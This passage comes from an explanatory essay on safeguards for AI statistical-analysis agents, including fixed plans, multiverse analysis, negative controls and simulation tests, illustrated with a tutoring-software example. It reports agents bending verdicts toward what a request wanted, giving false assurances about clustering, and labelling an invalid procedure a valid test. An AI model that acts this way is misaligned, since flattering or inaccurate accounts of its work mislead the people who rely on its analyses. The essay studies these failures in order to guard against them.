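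Of the 20 participants, 15 trained a model, and 11 of those 15 handed in a circular one. Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce an invalid solution. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, which left them less time to finish. Participants who trusted the agent more were more confident, but their work was no better.

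The job applicants had several days for this task, so the 11 of 15 is not a rate for ordinary work. It also doesn't measure how many applicants noticed the flaw, since some could have seen it and run out of time to fix it. A direct test would be to plant known errors in finished AI reports and count how many a statistician finds, as researchers have done with automated auditors.

Reviewers who read only the explanation may think the agent has dealt with a problem when it hasn't. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* asked models to predict which children would be referred to child protection again, so that officials could decide which cases to investigate. Investigated families receive services that lower the risk. In the simulated data, 30% of children would be referred again without an investigation and 10% with one, and officials investigate about half the cases. A model trained on all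 the records would predict an average risk of roughly 20%, which is too low for an official who wants to know the risk without an investigation. One remedy is to train only on cases that nobody investigated.

Without a hint, five recent models did this or something equivalent in 23% of their answers. In another 57%, the explanation mentioned that investigations affect the outcome, but the code didn't correct for it. Some of these answers included the caveat that the predictions depended on past practice continuing, which a careful reader could have acted on. When the prompt stated the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, 99% to 100% of the programs were right.

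This suggests that an expert can prevent some errors by specifying the problem well at the start, at least if they already know the answer. After the analysis, the expert should look at the steps where agents tend to fail. In Wu and colleagues' evaluation, these were mainly selecting patients and choosing regression variables. A reviewer can check both without rereading every line, by comparing the number of rows and the list of variables in the code with the plan.

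### Plans and decision rules

If analysts fix a plan before seeing any results, the usual guarantee on the false positive rate holds again, as long as the test's other assumptions are met. Following a decision rule set in advance also keeps them from fitting their conclusion to the results. But a plan doesn't make a bad method valid. If the education office plans a t-test on 4,000 pupils and sticks to it, the result will still be wrong.

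Researchers recommended fixing analysis plans in advance long before AI analysts existed, but the evidence on AI analysts is discouraging when no one else checks that the agent follows its plan. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code wrote a plan before every analysis, yet the share of its verdicts that were supportive still rose from 10% to 90% when the request asked for support. The agent had read the request before writing the plan, and nothing forced it to follow the plan's rules.

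Gao and Xiao divide the work differently. In their system, the agent that judges which methods are valid must also name the appropriate significance test before the system computes any estimates, and a program checks that it has. Another agent then writes the code. This makes it harder to switch tests after seeing the result, though Gao and Xiao don't report how many errors the rule prevents.

A person can also write the decision rule and withhold the outcome data until the plan is final. If the plan proves unsuitable, the analyst can still change it but should report what changed and why. Even careful researchers sometimes register a plan late. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered theirs after 17 participants had started, which is unlikely to matter for an effect as large as 86% but would matter more for a borderline one.

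### Running every reasonable analysis

A fixed plan still produces only one of the analyses that a reasonable person might have chosen. A *multiverse analysis* runs all the reasonable specifications and reports the whole range of results. It used to take too much work for most research teams. Gao and Xiao's system automates it with several agents, none of which checks its own work.

One agent reproduces the published result, and another lists the choices behind it, such as which cases to include or how to define the outcome. A third rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid. Valid options must fit the theory, be statistically sound and add something that other options don't cover. A fourth writes a program that runs the combinations, and a reviewing agent must approve the program before anyone reads the results.

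Gao and Xiao applied this to ten studies from a leading management journal, for a total of 1,755 specifications. For each study they counted how many valid specifications gave an effect in the published direction, and how many of those were also significant. Here are four of the ten:

| Study | Published direction | Also significant | What the result depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | Control variables |
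| C | 95% | 3% | Clustering at the level at which units received the treatment |
| H | 77% | 0% | A test based on the actual random assignment |
| J | 93% | 47% | A check on outcomes from before the treatment |

Study C resembles the tutoring example. Its original analysis clustered the data, but in groups smaller than those that received the treatment, like clustering pupils by class when whole schools bought the software. The direction of the effect held up in nearly every specification, but its significance did not.

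These percentages aren't probabilities that a finding is true, since a real effect can fail to reach significance in most specifications if the study is small. They also depend on which specifications are included. If half of the specifications for the tutoring data ignored clustering and only those came out significant, 50% would look like moderate support, even though all the significant results would be invalid. The options therefore need to be rated first, but a language model did the rating, and Gao and Xiao warn against treating its output as an automatic verdict. They also didn't choose the ten studies entirely at random, so we can't use the results to estimate how often published findings are fragile.

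The analysis leaves out any choice that no agent proposes. For example, most human finance teams averaged relative changes, but none of Gao and Xiao's agents did. Balaji and colleagues point to a similar problem with fixed lists of choices. When Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions into a prepared list, about a third of 1,120 items didn't fit, and one of the unlisted decisions changed a conclusion.

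ForkSCOPE, the system that Balaji and colleagues built, therefore starts from finished analyses. A language model reads the code and report of each run, marks every analytic decision and links it to the lines that carry it out. The model then groups decisions that answer the same question, and a person settles the doubtful cases. This also reveals what Balaji and colleagues call *silent decisions*, which are in the code but not in the report, such as dropping every pupil without a family income on record.

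ForkSCOPE needs many runs, and it can find only choices that at least one run made. Charting GPT-5.2's 158 runs on the finance task, for example, would not have revealed the option of trimming extreme values. Someone who knows the field should add missing options to the list, preferably before seeing how they affect the result.

### Disclosing the prompts

If analysts publish their prompts, readers can see whether someone asked for a balanced analysis or for one that supports a particular conclusion. Readers learn much less from a general statement that the analyst used AI. Turner notes that the farming experiment suggests people can't fully describe an agent's influence when asked afterwards.

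Publishing the prompts is not enough either. The preferences in that experiment came from an instruction that the participants never saw, so they could have published every word they typed without revealing it. A full record of the session would at least show what the agent had argued. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, a report on interviews with 17 scientists, says readers also need to know which methods an agent used, which files it opened and whether the results can be reproduced. Turner proposes standing instructions that tell the agent to state its choices and explain why an analyst might choose differently. This is sensible, but Turner offers no test of it.

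### Tests with a known answer

Before using a method on real data, analysts can measure its false positive rate on simulated data that resemble their own but contain no effect. If the rate is far above 5%, the method is unsuitable. They can then add an effect of a realistic size and measure how often the method detects it.

Kucharski's file of random numbers and Allen and Peterson's hospital data worked in this way and exposed faults in AI analysts. But neither test compared agents that had to do a trial run with agents that didn't, so the benefit of trial runs as a routine safeguard is an inference from statistical theory and human practice.

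A *negative control* tests for an effect in real data where there should be none, such as on an outcome the treatment can't influence. An apparent effect there points to a confounder or a faulty method. In Gao and Xiao's study J, 91 specifications gave a significant result in the published direction, but only one of them passed a check on outcomes from before the treatment. The other 90 also found an "effect" on those earlier outcomes, which the treatment could not have caused.

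Negative controls can go wrong too. For another study, one of Gao and Xiao's agents built a control that the real effect had contaminated, and the reviewing agent caught the mistake. In a small study, a control may also pass because the data are too noisy to reveal a problem.

The remaining check is to repeat the analysis on new data. If there is no effect and the test is valid, a chance finding has only a 2.5% probability of being significant again in the same direction. An analyst who can't collect more data can set some aside at the start, in a file the agent can't access. None of the experiments on AI analysts described so far measured how many false findings this check removes, so it is also carried over from human research.

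### The tutoring software, step by step

The education office could use all of these practices on its own question. This table shows what each would catch and how well researchers have tested it on AI analysts:

| Practice | Error it would catch | Evidence with AI analysts |
|---|---|---|
| State the estimand | Answering a question about averages | Full instructions gave 99–100% correct code on one type of problem |
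| Check rows and variables | Missing pupils, scores attached to the wrong school | Errors found at these steps, but no trial of the check |
| Fix a plan and decision rule | Reporting only the best subgroup | Agents' own plans did not prevent biased verdicts |
| Trial run on simulated data | Treating pupils as independent | Exposes faults, but not tested as a routine safeguard |
| Negative control | Crediting the software for better head teachers | Used in one system on published studies |
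| Multiverse analysis | Hiding a choice that decides the result | Used on ten published studies |
| Confirmation on new data | A chance finding | Carried over from human research |
| Disclose prompts and logs | A request for a favourable answer | Not tested as a remedy |

Before using the agent, the office writes down that it wants to know how much buying the software would change the average mathematics score of all pupils in the 24 schools that don't have it. This rules out studying only the pupils who use the software as recommended. A statistician then asks the schools whether any pupils skipped the test, confirms that the file has 4,000 rows and checks a few pupils' entries against school records.

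The plan names mathematics as the only outcome and compares school averages, not individual pupils. Suppose the software is worth its price if it raises scores by at least 5 points. The decision rule could be to recommend it if the whole 95% interval lies above 5, advise against it if the whole interval lies below 5, and otherwise report that the result is inconclusive.

Next, the office simulates 1,000 sets of 40 schools with no effect and a correlation of 0.1 between pupils at the same school. A t-test on individual pupils falsely finds an effect in about 55% of the sets, while a t-test on school averages does so in about 5%. The office then adds a real effect of 8 points, and the correct test, on school averages, detects it only about 11% of the time. This shows that 40 schools are too few before the office has looked at any real scores. The interval from the real scores runs from −14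 to 30, and the office concludes that the data can't settle the question.

Suppose the gap in national data is 8 points, with an interval from 6 to 10. The decision rule would now recommend the software. But as a negative control, the office runs the same comparison on scores from the year before any school bought the software, and finds that the buying schools were already 7 points ahead. The software can't have caused that earlier gap, which might be due to wealth or energetic head teachers.

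A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable specification and shows how much the result depends on these choices. Suppose there are two reasonable ways to measure scores, two ways to weight schools, two ways to treat small schools, and a choice of whether to adjust for earlier scores, which makes 16 specifications. The estimated effect is 7 to 9 points in the eight that leave out earlier scores and 0.5 to 2 points in the eight that adjust for them. Reporting only that all 16 effects are positive would be badly misleading because it would hide this difference in size. Taking a vote among the specifications wouldn't help either, because the eight that leave out earlier scores are less credible. Earlier scores can influence both the decision to buy and the later results.

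Next year's scores from the same schools would not confirm the effect well, because the same head teachers would probably still be there and the gap would return. A lottery would solve this, but about 535 schools would have to take part, half of them with the software, for an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point effect. If the schools' earlier results explain 80% of the differences between them, about 140 schools would be enough. The office would therefore need to work with other regions. Whatever it decides, its report should include the prompts, the plan and all 16 results.

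### What the practices cost and how they become routine

The computing is cheap. Gao and Xiao's system cost between $28 and $96 per study and took two to five hours of agent time. Human attention is scarcer. The experts in Ma and colleagues' experiment left work unfinished because of the time they spent on scrutiny, and an employer who counts completed reports would have rated them below people who handed in circular models. A lottery among schools takes at least a year. Setting half of the data aside makes the standard error about 41% larger, which is hard to accept in a small study.

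Not every analysis needs every practice. Writing down the estimand and counting rows take minutes, so there is little reason to skip either. A lottery makes sense for an expensive purchase that is hard to undo, but not for a decision the office can reverse next term.

Such procedures can also be followed mechanically. An agent asked whether it has accounted for clustering can answer yes after clustering by the wrong group. Human researchers give false assurances too. In five of Gao and Xiao's ten studies, the published text said the results were robust, but the study's own data didn't support that claim. One of Gao and Xiao's agents labelled an invalid procedure a randomisation test, which would have satisfied any checklist that required one.

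Gao and Xiao respond by requiring evidence that another agent or a program can inspect, such as a reproduced estimate or the code itself, rather than accepting an agent's statement that it has completed a task. The office could likewise ask for the false positive rate from the trial run instead of a ticked box. But that rate is only as reliable as the simulation. If the person or agent who writes the simulation leaves out the resemblance between pupils at the same school, the t-test on 4,000 pupils will pass with a false positive rate of 5%.
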